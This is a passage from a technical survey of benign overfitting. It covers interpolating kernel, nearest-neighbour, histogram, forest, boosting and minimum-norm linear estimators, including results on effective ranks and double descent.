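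where c = (2^(a/d)/(a/d − 1))^(1/(a/d − 1)), and C₁ and C₂ depend only on the ratio a/d. For a = 2d, the clean error lies between a multiple of p⁴ and a multiple of p(ln(1/p))². It never reaches zero, but it is small when few labels are wrong. As a falls towards d, the power c goes to infinity and the lower bound vanishes. This fits the result of Devroye and colleagues, which makes overfitting benign at a = d.

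If a is less than d, overfitting can be catastrophic. For each such exponent, Barzilai and colleagues constructed a population in which the clean error stays above a positive constant that does not depend on p. This is a worst-case result, and the classifier may do well on other populations. The lower bound for a above d applies to every population that meets their mild regularity conditions.

The proofs depend on how weight falls with distance. The volume within distance r of x is proportional to r^d, so the i-th nearest training point lies at a distance roughly proportional to i^(1/d). Its weight is therefore roughly proportional to i^(−a/d). With a million training points spaced exactly this way, the weight divides as follows.

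| Exponent a | Nearest point | Nearest 100 points | Farthest 500,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d | 61% | 99.4% | 0.00006% |
| d | 7% | 36% | 5% |
| d/2 | 0.05% | 0.9% | 29% |

When a is above d, the sum of i^(−a/d) converges, so for some fixed k the k nearest neighbours outweigh all the rest, however large the sample becomes. The prediction is correct if all k have the correct label, so the clean error is at most about kp. With probability p^k, all k have the wrong label and the prediction is wrong. The full proof refines this sketch to allow for random distances. The classifier behaves much like a vote among k neighbours, except that it also fits every training label.

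When a is below d, the sum grows as a power of n, and distant points together far outweigh near ones. Barzilai and colleagues exploited this by placing a small share of the population in a central ball, where the correct label is −1, and the rest in a surrounding ring, where it is +1. At any new input in the ball, the many points in the ring outweigh the few nearby ones, so the classifier mislabels almost the whole ball apart from the training points.

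Their first experiment used a one-variable version, with 10% of the inputs between 0 and 0.25 and 90% between 0.75 and 1. With an exponent of 0.4, the weights at the middle of the smaller group add up to about 1.01n for the larger group and 0.38n for the smaller one. The classifier gives the wrong label throughout the smaller group, and would do so even if every training label were correct. The training error is still zero. This regime is called catastrophic overfitting, but the error here is bias from averaging too widely, not a result of fitting noise.

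In simulations with 2,000 training points, averaged over 50 runs, the clean error rose quickly to 10% at every noise level as *a* fell below 1, because the classifier mislabelled the entire smaller group. Above 1, the error increased gradually and depended on *p*. Smaller and larger samples gave the same pattern at *p* = 0.04, so the asymmetry also occurs with finite data.

A second experiment placed the inputs on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, with 10% of them in a cap around one pole. The best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface, rather than 3, the number of coordinates. Barzilai and colleagues expect their theorems to extend to such data but did not prove it. For consistency alone, *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022) had already used a version of the Hilbert kernel to construct an interpolating classifier for data on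 curved surfaces of this kind.

Analysts seldom know a data set's true dimension. Barzilai and colleagues therefore suggest guessing too high rather than too low, because too large an exponent leads only to tempered overfitting.

### Limiting the average to nearby points

In these results, the estimator can fail when the exponent is below d, yet the optimality theorem of Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov requires an exponent below d/2. These are compatible because the theorem's kernel gives no weight to points beyond the bandwidth h. In the one-variable example with an exponent of 0.4, every point of the larger group is at least 0.5 away from the smaller group. A bandwidth of 0.1 excludes all of those points, so the classifier recovers the correct label almost everywhere in the smaller group as the sample grows.

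A low exponent spreads the weight widely over the points in the average. This causes a large bias if the average covers the whole input space, but within a small window it cancels the noise. The bandwidth limits the bias separately, so the analyst no longer has to control both bias and noise with the exponent alone.

The number of neighbours can replace the bandwidth. The weighted interpolating nearest-neighbour scheme of Belkin, Hsu and Mitra averages the responses at the k nearest training points, with weights proportional to ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−a), where a is between 0 and d/2. It fits the data exactly for every k. The window is wider where the data are sparser.

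For a regression function of smoothness β up to 1 and evenly spread inputs, the excess risk is at most

L² E[ρ^(2β)] + σ²(k e^(−k/4) + d/(c₀(d − 2a)k))

where L is the constant in the smoothness condition, ρ is the distance from x to the (k + 1)-th nearest training point, and c₀ depends on the shape of the region that contains the inputs. The first term bounds the squared bias and the second the variance. Their orders depend on k in the same way as for ordinary k-nearest neighbours, so k of order n^(2β/(2β+d)) again gives the minimax rate. The slower rate in an earlier version of the paper came from a looser analysis.

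Because both methods reach the same rate, a comparison between them depends on the constants. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Benefit of Interpolation in Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, calculated these for smooth regression functions and exponents below d/3. At the same k, interpolating weights multiply the variance of the ordinary method by

1 + a²/(d(d − 2a))

and its squared bias by

(1 − 2a/(d(d + 2 − a)))²

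With two input variables and a = 1/3, the variance rises by 4% and the squared bias falls by 17%. For small a, the variance rises in proportion to a², whereas the bias falls in proportion to a, so a slight singularity always lowers the total error in large samples. As a grows, the total error falls to a minimum and then rises, although the training error is zero for every positive a.

Interpolating weights work best with slightly more neighbours than equal weights, because the extra neighbours offset their higher variance. Xing and colleagues find that when each method uses its own best k, the ratio of the two methods' excess risks depends only on a and d, and is the same for regression and classification. They also compare both methods with optimally weighted nearest neighbours, whose weights decrease with distance but stay bounded, so this method does not interpolate. Their formulas give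 the following reductions in excess risk relative to equal weights.

| Input variables | Best interpolating weights | Optimal weights, no exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The differences vanish as the number of variables grows, because the k nearest points then lie at almost equal distances from x and so have almost equal weights. Interpolation also makes classification slightly more stable when each method uses its best k, meaning that two classifiers built from independent samples disagree less often.

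These gains are real but small, and Xing and colleagues do not recommend the interpolating version for practical use because the ordinary one is simpler. The improvement comes from giving closer neighbours more weight, not from exact fit, and the optimal weights do this better without reproducing the training responses.

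## Is exact fit more than a harmless change at the data points?

An analyst can make any estimator interpolate by storing the training responses and returning them at the training inputs. If the inputs have a density, this leaves the expected error unchanged, which Peng and Yang call unsurprising under squared loss. A sceptic could argue that the singular kernel's narrow spikes do little more than this, so zero training error is not evidence for or against an estimator.

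The argument holds only if the inputs vary continuously. In an experiment that repeats the same few doses, new cases have the same inputs as old ones, and at those inputs every interpolating estimator has an expected squared error of 2σ². An online notebook, *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), notes that this figure does not distinguish between interpolators, although some predict much better than others when the inputs vary at random.

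### Good and bad histograms

Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime*, gave the sceptic's argument a precise form. They began with a histogram, which cuts the input space into equal cubes of width s and predicts the average response in each cube. They then placed a much smaller cube around every training input and changed the prediction inside it to the observed response. The result is an inflated histogram:

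f̂(x) = h(x) + Σ bᵢ 1ᵢ(x)

Here h is the histogram, 1ᵢ(x) equals 1 in the small cube around xᵢ and 0 elsewhere, and bᵢ = yᵢ − h(xᵢ).

The small cubes must not overlap or cross a boundary between large ones, so Mücke and Steinwart shift the grid to suit the data. Along each coordinate they divide the width s into n + 1 strips, which repeat from one large cube to the next. The n training points occupy at most n of these strips, so at least one strip is empty, and a boundary through its middle avoids every point.

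If no two cases share an input, the formula fits every response whatever h is. Mücke and Steinwart's good rule uses the ordinary averages for h. Their bad rule uses the same averages with the sign reversed, so it predicts −0.5 where the local average is 0.5. Both rules fit the data and belong to the same class of functions.

Suppose the large cubes shrink slowly enough that each gains training points as n grows, while the small cubes shrink fast enough that their total probability tends to zero. The good rule then converges to the regression function f, and the bad rule converges to −f. The bad rule's excess risk tends to 4E[f(X)²], four times that of an estimator that always predicts zero.

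Mücke and Steinwart also proved rates. If f has smoothness β up to 1 and s = n^(−1/(2β+d)), the good rule's excess risk is, with high probability, at most a constant times ln(n) n^(−2β/(2β+d)). This is the minimax rate apart from the logarithmic factor. The bad rule converges to −f with the same high-probability bound.

The two rules agree where inputs recur. If age in whole years is the only input, many cases share each value, and no function can match all their responses. Predicting the average response at each age then minimises training error. This averages out noise, so minimising training error is informative in this case, and both rules converge to f at every input that has positive probability.

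Empirical risk minimisation means choosing a function with the smallest average training loss from some class. Classical theory shows that if the class is small enough, every such minimiser predicts well. The class of inflated histograms is too large for this guarantee. Some of its minimisers converge to f, some converge to −f, and some converge to f arbitrarily slowly. The class also contains the ordinary histogram, which predicts as well as the good rule but usually has a positive training error. Zero training error is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good prediction in this class.

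### The same result for neural networks

Mücke and Steinwart extended the construction to networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They used 2d units in the first hidden layer and one in the second to build a function that is 1 inside a box, 0 outside it and steeply sloped near the edge. One such function for each large and small cube, suitably scaled, gives a continuous version of the inflated histogram. A network with 4dn units in the first layer and 2n in the second can represent both the good and the bad rule. For 1,000 training points and ten input variables, that is 40,000 and 2,000 units.

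Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the training error. If gradient descent starts at the bad network, it stays there because the training error is already zero. Mücke and Steinwart conclude that proving gradient descent reaches a global minimum cannot guarantee good prediction unless the proof also specifies which minimum. Conversely, a network that copies the ordinary histogram predicts well but is generally not even a local minimum, because raising or lowering a small box around a missed response immediately reduces the training error.

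Their training procedure sets the weights directly, and they call it useless in practice. The theorem therefore shows that bad exact fits exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that implicit regularisation by the training algorithm explains why networks predict well.

### Can one separate the fit from the prediction?

The continuity of some interpolating curves is a weak reply to the sceptic. Belkin and colleagues' estimator is continuous when its kernel fades to zero at the edge of the window, but so is the ReLU version of the bad rule, and Peng and Yang note that an analyst can join hand-made spikes to the rest of the curve continuously, or even smoothly. Peng and Yang also describe singular kernels in much the same terms as inflated histograms, since both return to a good estimator once x leaves a very small neighbourhood of the data.

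For many estimators, the same step produces both the exact fit and the predictions, so the analyst cannot change one without changing the other. Even the singular kernel, whose spikes are extremely narrow, has a higher variance between the training points than a plain average over the same window. If a method limits how sharply its curve can bend, the effect of noise must spread further. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) uses a geometric argument to locate the harmful neighbourhoods around training points.

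Exact fit can also confine noise better than smoothing does. In plots with binary responses, Belkin and colleagues observed that each training point affected a wider stretch of the curve under the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel than under the singular kernel. They left open whether other interpolating methods behave similarly. Ensembles of decision trees are a practical test because analysts use them widely and often grow the trees until they fit the data exactly.

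### Forests and boosting

A decision tree splits the input space repeatedly, one variable at a time, and predicts the average response (or the majority label) in each final cell, or leaf. If every leaf holds one training point, the tree interpolates. A random forest averages many such trees. Each tree uses a bootstrap sample (n draws with replacement from the training data) and considers only a random subset of the variables at each split. AdaBoost (1996) fits trees in sequence, each time giving more weight to the cases that the latest tree misclassified, and predicts by a weighted vote of all the trees.

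Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, argue that both methods produce "spiked-smooth" classifiers. Each tree fits some noisy labels, but usually only within a thin strip of the input space. The strips differ between trees, so voting removes most of the wrong predictions and leaves only those in small regions around the noisy points.

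They illustrate how much the shape of these regions matters with 20 training points in a square, placed so that each of 20 rows and 20 columns contains one. The best prediction is +1 everywhere, but five points have the label −1 by chance. Three classifiers can all fit these labels:

| Where the classifier predicts −1 | Share of the square | With more points |
|---|---|---|
| Only the five small cells that contain the noisy points | 1.25% | Tends to zero |
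| Every cell where a noisy point's row crosses a noisy point's column | 6.25% | Stays the same |
| The five whole columns that contain the noisy points | 25% | Stays the same |

Wyner and colleagues expect the first pattern from large trees. The second can arise from boosting stumps, which are trees with a single split.

In a simulation with 400 points in a square and 20% of the labels wrong, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier mislabelled 21% of the square, AdaBoost 13% and a random forest 6%. In another with 5,000 points and 20 variables, AdaBoost mislabelled 0.08% of new cases after 1,000 rounds, and the forest 0.01%. All these classifiers fitted every training label. But the correct label was the same everywhere, so a classifier that ignored the inputs and always predicted that label would have made no mistakes.

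A third simulation had a real pattern to learn, because the more likely label inside a circle differed from the one outside it. The lowest achievable error was 10%. AdaBoost and the forest each had an error of about 13%, compared with 18% for a single tree pruned to avoid overfitting and 20% for one nearest neighbour. These results show that one small tree is too crude to capture a circle, but testing whether exact fit helped the forest would require a comparison with a forest of shallower trees.

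Boosting also averages, though less obviously than a forest does. Wyner and colleagues split 1,000 rounds of AdaBoost into ten blocks of 100 and found that each block alone fitted all the training labels. The full classifier is therefore a weighted sum of ten interpolating classifiers, and their errors partly cancel. To test this, they placed new cases very close to the wrongly labelled training points in the 20-variable simulation. AdaBoost's error on these cases kept falling long after its training error had reached zero, while a one-nearest-neighbour classifier got every case wrong.

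The cancellation depends on the blocks making different errors. In another simulation, with five variables, the average correlation between the errors of AdaBoost's blocks was 0.49, compared with 0.81 for groups of trees from a random forest and 0.92 for trees that differed only in their bootstrap samples.

Wyner and colleagues also tested the classifier on real recordings of 5,404 vowels, which it had to label as nasal or oral. They trained it on 70% of the recordings, then repeated the experiment with 100 randomly chosen training labels reversed.

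| Method | Error, original labels | Error, 100 labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost with large trees | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Random forest | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| One nearest neighbour | 10.5% | 12.6% |

On four of five other data sets, adding 5% label noise again harmed one-nearest-neighbour significantly more than the two ensembles.

The broader claim is that the ensembles succeed because of interpolation, not in spite of it. The best support comes from the five-variable simulation, where boosted stumps never reached zero training error. After 250 rounds, they still differed from the best rule on 141 of 1,000 new cases, compared with 116 for large trees. Stumps also began to overfit after about 25 rounds, so leaving some training error did not protect against noise. But large trees differ from stumps in flexibility as well as in fit, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

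### Do bootstrap forests interpolate?

Whether a forest fits its training data exactly depends on the task. Any given training point has about a 63% chance of appearing in a bootstrap sample. Wyner and colleagues point out that in classification, most trees are therefore trained on the point and vote for its observed label, so a large forest almost certainly fits that label.

In regression, the forest averages its trees' predictions instead of counting votes. About 37% of the trees were not trained on a given data point, so the forest's prediction moves only about 63% of the way from those trees' average prediction to the observed response. Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2022), in *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, therefore studied forests in which every tree uses all the data. The trees then differ only because of the random choice of variables.

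### When interpolating forests are consistent

The simplest forest analysed is the centred forest, which cuts each cell in half along a randomly chosen variable, regardless of where the data lie. Separating all n training points this way takes a depth of at least about 2 log₂ n, or about n² leaves. With 1,024 points, that is about a million leaves, at least 99.9% of them empty. An empty leaf predicts zero, so the forest predicts almost zero nearly everywhere. This bias, rather than fitting noise, makes the forest inconsistent. Even with only n leaves, about 37% are empty, and the same bias keeps the forest inconsistent.

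Median forests avoid empty leaves by cutting each cell at the median of the training inputs in it. If n is a power of two, log₂ n cuts leave exactly one point in every leaf. Arnould and colleagues proved that the average over infinitely many such trees is consistent when there are at least two input variables and f has bounded slopes. Its excess risk is at most

C₁ (1 − 3/(4d))^(log₂ n) + C₂ σ² (log₂ n)^(−(d−1)/2)

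where C₁ depends on d and the slopes of f, and C₂ depends only on d.

The first term bounds the bias. Each cut falls on a given variable with probability 1/d, and then roughly halves the leaf's width in that direction. On average, each cut therefore multiplies the squared width by 1 − 1/d + 1/(4d) = 1 − 3/(4d).

The second term bounds the variance. Each tree predicts with a single response, so the variance at x is σ² times the probability that two independently grown trees use the same training point to predict at x. The trees tend to use different points when they cut the variables in different proportions. With two variables, the chance that two trees cut each variable the same number of times as each other is 18% with 1,024 training points and 13% with about a million. With one variable, every tree is the same, so averaging removes no noise.

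This cancels noise slowly. With three variables, increasing the sample from a thousand to a million only halves the variance bound. Arnould and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that if the trees stop splitting with about n^α points in each leaf, for a small enough α, the error falls as n^(−α). So even a small departure from exact fit improves the guaranteed rate.

They also measured the interpolation zone, the region where the prediction depends on a single training point. For the infinite median forest, its expected volume is at most 2(2/n)^(d−1), or 0.4% of the input space for 1,000 points and two variables. The zone has to vanish for the forest to be consistent, because predictions inside it contain all of one response's noise. But it shrinks much faster than the variance bound. If that bound is close to the actual variance, as a similar lower bound for simpler forests suggests,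 most of the error added by exact fit arises outside the zone, where the trees still rely on too few different points. The measure-zero argument leaves out this error because it starts with predictions that are already good and changes them only at the data points.

No comparable theorem covers Breiman's standard forest, which also uses the responses to choose its cuts. Arnould and colleagues simulated it with 2,000 fully grown trees, no bootstrap and a third of the variables available at each split. The forest interpolated, and its excess risk fell towards zero as the sample grew in every model they tried. A bootstrap version that did not interpolate showed the same decline. But finite-sample simulations cannot prove consistency, and a logarithmic rate would be hard to recognise in them.

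Averaging is more effective with deeper trees, because the number of possible trees grows roughly exponentially with depth and the trees can therefore differ more from one another. But depth controls both the fit and the variance. A singular kernel fits the data exactly at every bandwidth, whereas a forest interpolates only when its trees are fully grown. An analyst who makes the trees shallower to average out more noise has to accept some training error.

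## When does the smallest-norm exact solution act as if it had a penalty?

Linear regression with more features than observations can avoid the forest's conflict between smoothing and exact fit, because infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. The one with the smallest norm can predict almost as well as if the analyst had added a ridge penalty. This implicit penalty comes from the data, and its size depends on how the variance is spread over the features.

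### Choosing one exact solution

Let X be a matrix with one row for each of n observations and one column for each of p features, and let each response be yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ. When p is larger than n, the equations Xb = y generally have infinitely many solutions. The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients:

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Suppose a single observation has features (1, 2) and response 5. The coefficient vectors (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly, with squared lengths of 25, 10 and 5. The shortest exact solution is (1, 2), which points in the same direction as the feature vector. Ridge regression with penalty λ gives (1, 2) × 5/(5 + λ), which approaches this solution as λ goes to zero.

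In general, β̂ is a linear combination of the rows of X. Any other exact solution equals β̂ plus a vector at right angles to every row, and by Pythagoras' theorem that extra vector makes that solution longer than β̂.

An analyst can get this solution without aiming for it, by running gradient descent on the squared training error from b = 0. Each step replaces b with b + tXᵀ(y − Xb), where t is the step size. This adds a combination of the rows of X, so b stays in the space that the rows span, and β̂ is the only exact solution in that space. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) use this argument in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* to show that gradient descent converges to β̂ if t is small enough. The survey by Bartlett and colleagues notes that, from any other starting point, gradient descent converges to the exact solution closest to that point.

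A small norm does not guarantee good predictions. The prediction at a new input x is a weighted sum of the responses, with weights (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx. Its accuracy therefore depends on XXᵀ, the n-by-n matrix of inner products between observations.

### The penalty in the weak features

Suppose that the features are uncorrelated, have mean zero and have variances s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_p. This loses little generality, since rotating any set of features to its principal components makes them uncorrelated and leaves the length of b unchanged. Call the first k features strong and the rest weak, and let S and W be the corresponding columns of X. Then

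XXᵀ = SSᵀ + WWᵀ

Each diagonal entry of WWᵀ is the sum of one observation's squared weak features, which averages τ = s_{k+1} + … + s_p. Each off-diagonal entry is an inner product between two observations. Its positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so it averages zero with a standard deviation of √(Σ sⱼ²), summed over the weak features. If there are many weak features of similar variance, the diagonal dominates and

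WWᵀ ≈ τI

where I is the identity matrix. With 100,000 weak features of variance v, for example, the diagonal entries are about 100,000v and the off-diagonal ones about 316v. Small entries can still add up over many observations, so the eigenvalues of WWᵀ are a stricter test. For 1,000 observations, random-matrix theory puts them between about 0.81τ and 1.21τ.

The coefficients of the strong features are therefore

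β̂_S = Sᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y ≈ Sᵀ(SSᵀ + τI)⁻¹y

This is the formula for ridge regression of y on the strong features alone with a penalty of τ, so the summed variance of the weak features acts as an implicit penalty.

The ridge fit on the strong features leaves residuals e = y − Sβ̂_S ≈ τ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The weak coefficients are Wᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y ≈ Wᵀe/τ. At the training inputs, the weak features therefore contribute WWᵀe/τ ≈ e, which makes up the difference between the smooth ridge fit and the data.

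At a new input with weak features w, the weak coefficients contribute wᵀWᵀe/τ. Each training residual is multiplied by the inner product of w and the weak features of its own input, divided by τ. These two sets of features are unrelated, so with 100,000 equal weak features the multiplier averages zero and has a standard deviation of 316/100,000, or about 0.3%. The weak coefficients therefore reproduce each residual in full at its own training input but add very little of it to predictions elsewhere. 1,000 residuals with variance σ² add about 1,000 × 0.003² × σ², or 0.01σ², to the variance of the prediction.

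*A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property* (Lecué and Shang, 2023) bases its whole analysis on this split between a ridge estimator and an overfitting component. The split resembles the singular kernel's split into a smooth curve and narrow spikes, except that here the noise stays local because a new case's weak features are nearly orthogonal to those of every training case.

### Two effective ranks

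For this to work, there must be few strong features compared with n, and the weak ones must spread the noise widely enough. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, measured these requirements with two effective ranks, both summed over j > k:

r_k = Σ sⱼ / s_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ sⱼ)² / Σ sⱼ²

If all the weak features have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of weak features. Otherwise both are smaller, and R_k lies between r_k and r_k².

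The rank r_k determines where the strong features end. A feature with variance s adds about ns to XXᵀ along a single direction. If ns is much larger than τ, that feature keeps WWᵀ from being close to τI. Bartlett, Long and colleagues therefore define k* as the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant.

Their theorem covers features that are linear combinations of independent variables with light tails. If k* is below a certain fraction of n, the label noise contributes an excess risk of

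σ²(k*/n + n/R)

up to constant factors, where R is R_k at k = k*. The upper bound holds with high probability and the lower bound on average. If k* is above that fraction, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ².

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n observations. The term n/R is the noise that the weak features add to new predictions, and it generalises the calculation above to unequal variances.

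Suppose 1,000 observations have 10 strong features with variance 1 and 100,000 weak features with equal, smaller variances. If the weak variance is small enough for k* to be 10, then k*/n = 10/1,000 and n/R = 1,000/100,000. Each term is 0.01, so the estimator's variance is about 0.02σ², up to constants. For normally distributed features, a direct calculation gives almost exactly that figure. With only 10,000 weak features, n/R would be 0.1.

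The weak variance determines the penalty τ but doesn't affect n/R. For a strong feature with variance 1, the penalty is added to a sum of squares of about 1,000, so it shrinks the coefficient by a fraction τ/(1,000 + τ). If the signal lies entirely in the strong features, the approximate results are as follows.

| Summed weak variance τ | Shrinkage of strong coefficients | Squared bias, as a share of the signal | Variance from strong features | Variance from weak features | Training error |
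|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.0100σ² | 0.01σ² | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0098σ² | 0.01σ² | 0 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.008 | 0.0083σ² | 0.01σ² | 0 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0025σ² | 0.01σ² | 0 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 0.83 | 0.0001σ² | 0.01σ² | 0 |

An analyst could move from one row to another by multiplying the weak features by a constant, which would be a tuning parameter, like the singular kernel's bandwidth.

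### Which sets of features qualify

Bartlett, Long and colleagues call a sequence of problems benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all tend to zero. This is very restrictive when there are infinitely many features and their variances stay fixed as n grows. If sⱼ = 1/j², for example, r_k is roughly k, so k* is roughly bn and k*/n does not shrink. For variances of the form j^(−a) (ln(j + 1))^(−c), Bartlett, Long and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign exactly when a = 1 and c > 1, so the variances must fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum. Even then, the definitions imply that k*/n and n/R shrink only in proportion to 1/ln n, the same slow rate as the Hilbert kernel with no bandwidth.

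When the number of features is finite but grows with n, many more patterns of variances make overfitting benign. Suppose the variances decay exponentially and measurement error adds a small variance ε to each of p features. Overfitting is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance, pε, is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The measurement error acts as the penalty. If it is too small, too many features stand out above it and count as strong.

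### What the signal must look like

A low variance is of little use if the estimator loses the signal. The survey by Bartlett and colleagues gives a bound, due to Tsigler and Bartlett, under which the squared bias is at most a constant times

(τ/n)² Σ βⱼ²/sⱼ + Σ sⱼβⱼ²

with the first sum over the strong features and the second over the weak ones. The sum over the strong features is the bias that a ridge penalty of τ would cause. The sum over the weak features is all the variation in the response that they explain. The estimator thus loses nearly all of the signal in the weak features, because it uses them to fit residuals and not to learn their coefficients.

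Both sums are small when nearly all of the signal lies in features whose variance is well above τ/n. In the example with τ = 10, the bound is 0.0001 times the squared length of β. The 2019 theorem's cruder bias bound ignored where the signal lies and, apart from constants, gives 0.14 times the squared length of β for the same example.

Lecué and Shang proved a matching lower bound for normally distributed features, so the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Whether overfitting is benign therefore depends on the feature variances and the signal together. They also extended the upper bounds to much heavier-tailed data, so the mechanism does not require normality.

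### Equal variances and double descent

The opposite extreme has no strong features at all. Suppose that every feature has variance 1, that p and n grow together with p/n = γ, and that β has squared length r². For γ below 1, ordinary least squares has an excess risk of σ²γ/(1 − γ), all of it variance. For γ above 1, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues show that the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution tends to

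r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

The squared bias is r²(1 − 1/γ) because, without noise, the minimum-norm solution is the projection of β onto the space that the n rows span. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random n-dimensional space keeps, on average, a fraction n/p = 1/γ of its squared length, so a fraction 1 − 1/γ is lost.

The variance is σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. When p is slightly larger than n, some eigenvalues are close to zero, so their reciprocals are very large. When p is much larger than n, all n eigenvalues are close to p, and the sum is about n/p. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formulas give these values.

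| p/n | Training error | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.95 | 0.01 | 4.96 |

The risk rises without limit as p approaches n and then falls again. Belkin and co-workers named this pattern double descent after seeing it in neural networks and random forests. The first descent is missing from the table because the formulas assume the features carry the entire signal at every value of p. In practice, the first features an analyst adds usually reduce bias, which gives the left part of the curve the textbook U shape.

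At p = n there is just one exact solution, so the estimator equals it, however long it is. More features allow a shorter solution, because the fit can be spread across more columns. In the example, the squared length of β̂ falls from about 14.5 at p/n = 1.1 to 1.25 at p/n = 5. The variance falls with it, while the bias rises because the estimator recovers less of β. Bias and variance so still move in opposite directions beyond the peak, even though the training error is zero throughout. The only difference is that the number of features no longer measures flexibility, as the spline with 42 basis functions already suggested.

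According to *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026), Breiman and Freedman derived the risk for p up to n in the normal case decades before anyone used the term double descent. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) cites a proof that adding features with suitably chosen distributions can give the risk curve any number of peaks at chosen places.

The second descent is also not a reason to add features. If r² is no larger than σ², then for every p above n the minimum-norm solution is worse than predicting zero everywhere. If r² is larger, as in the example, the risk has a local minimum (here at p/n = 1.8) and then rises back towards r², the risk of predicting zero. In both cases the lowest risk is at small p/n, and a well-chosen ridge penalty would do better than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio.

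When the features have equal variances, the bias stays large because all the features are weak. At p/n = 100, the estimator's variance is almost zero, but it has lost 99% of the signal. A larger sample helps only by reducing p/n, and the estimator stops interpolating before the bias disappears.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues also studied two cases in which extra features help. In one, some of the signal lies in features the analyst left out, so adding features can reduce bias even beyond p = n. If enough of the signal is missing, risk can be lowest in the interpolating range. In the other, the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables that determine the response. Each new feature adds information about those variables, and for natural parameter values the risk keeps falling as p/n grows. This is the hidden-penalty case again, because the hidden variables create a few strong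 directions and the measurement noise creates many weak ones.

### Other norms

The sum of squares is one of several ways to measure the size of a solution. The ℓ_q norm of b is (Σ |bⱼ|^q)^(1/q). It is the ordinary length for q = 2 and the sum of absolute values for q = 1, and it approaches the largest absolute value as q goes to infinity. For a single observation with features (1, 2) and response 5, the smallest exact solution is (0, 2.5) under ℓ₁, (1, 2) under ℓ₂ and (1.67, 1.67) under ℓ_∞. As q increases, the coefficients go from being concentrated on a few features to being more even in size.

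Even without a penalty, mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, can be set up to converge to the minimum-ℓ_q solution for any q between 1 and infinity, as Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026) recall in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator*.

Without noise, ℓ₁ works best when only a few coefficients differ from zero, and it can recover such a β exactly. Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, studied the noisy case with equal-variance normal features and a single non-zero coefficient. If p = n², their bounds and earlier ones imply the following rates for large samples, up to constants and logarithmic factors in the two middle rows.

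| Norm minimised | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 1/ln n |
| ℓ₁.₁ | n^(−0.7) |
| ℓ₁.₂ | n^(−0.4) |
| ℓ₂ | does not shrink |

Minimising the ℓ₂ norm spreads the noise thinly over all p features, which makes it nearly harmless, but it spreads the signal too and so loses it. Minimising the ℓ₁ norm keeps the signal concentrated, but it also concentrates the noise on relatively few features, where it affects new predictions. An ℓ_q norm with q slightly above 1 keeps most of the signal and still dilutes the noise. The strength of the preference for sparse solutions therefore involves a trade-off, even though the training error is always zero. No choice of norm removes the effect of noise entirely, since every interpolator in this setting has an excess risk of at least order σ²n/p.

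The best criterion for choosing among exact solutions also depends on the true coefficients. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, let p and n grow in proportion and derive a lower bound on the error of exact solutions that minimise a convex function of the coefficients. Under certain conditions on the distribution of the true coefficients, they construct the convex function whose minimiser attains this bound.

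The exact solution with the smallest Euclidean norm has the lowest expected error of any exact solution when the features have equal variances and the true coefficients are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean zero. The best estimate of β is then a ridge solution, which is a combination of the rows of X. The minimum-norm solution is the exact solution closest to this estimate, for the same reason that gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution.

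Until recently, results for norms other than ℓ₂ assumed normally distributed features. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Bizeul, 2026) removed this assumption for norms between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, except those very close to ℓ₁. Its sharp bounds also cover features that take only the values +1 and −1.

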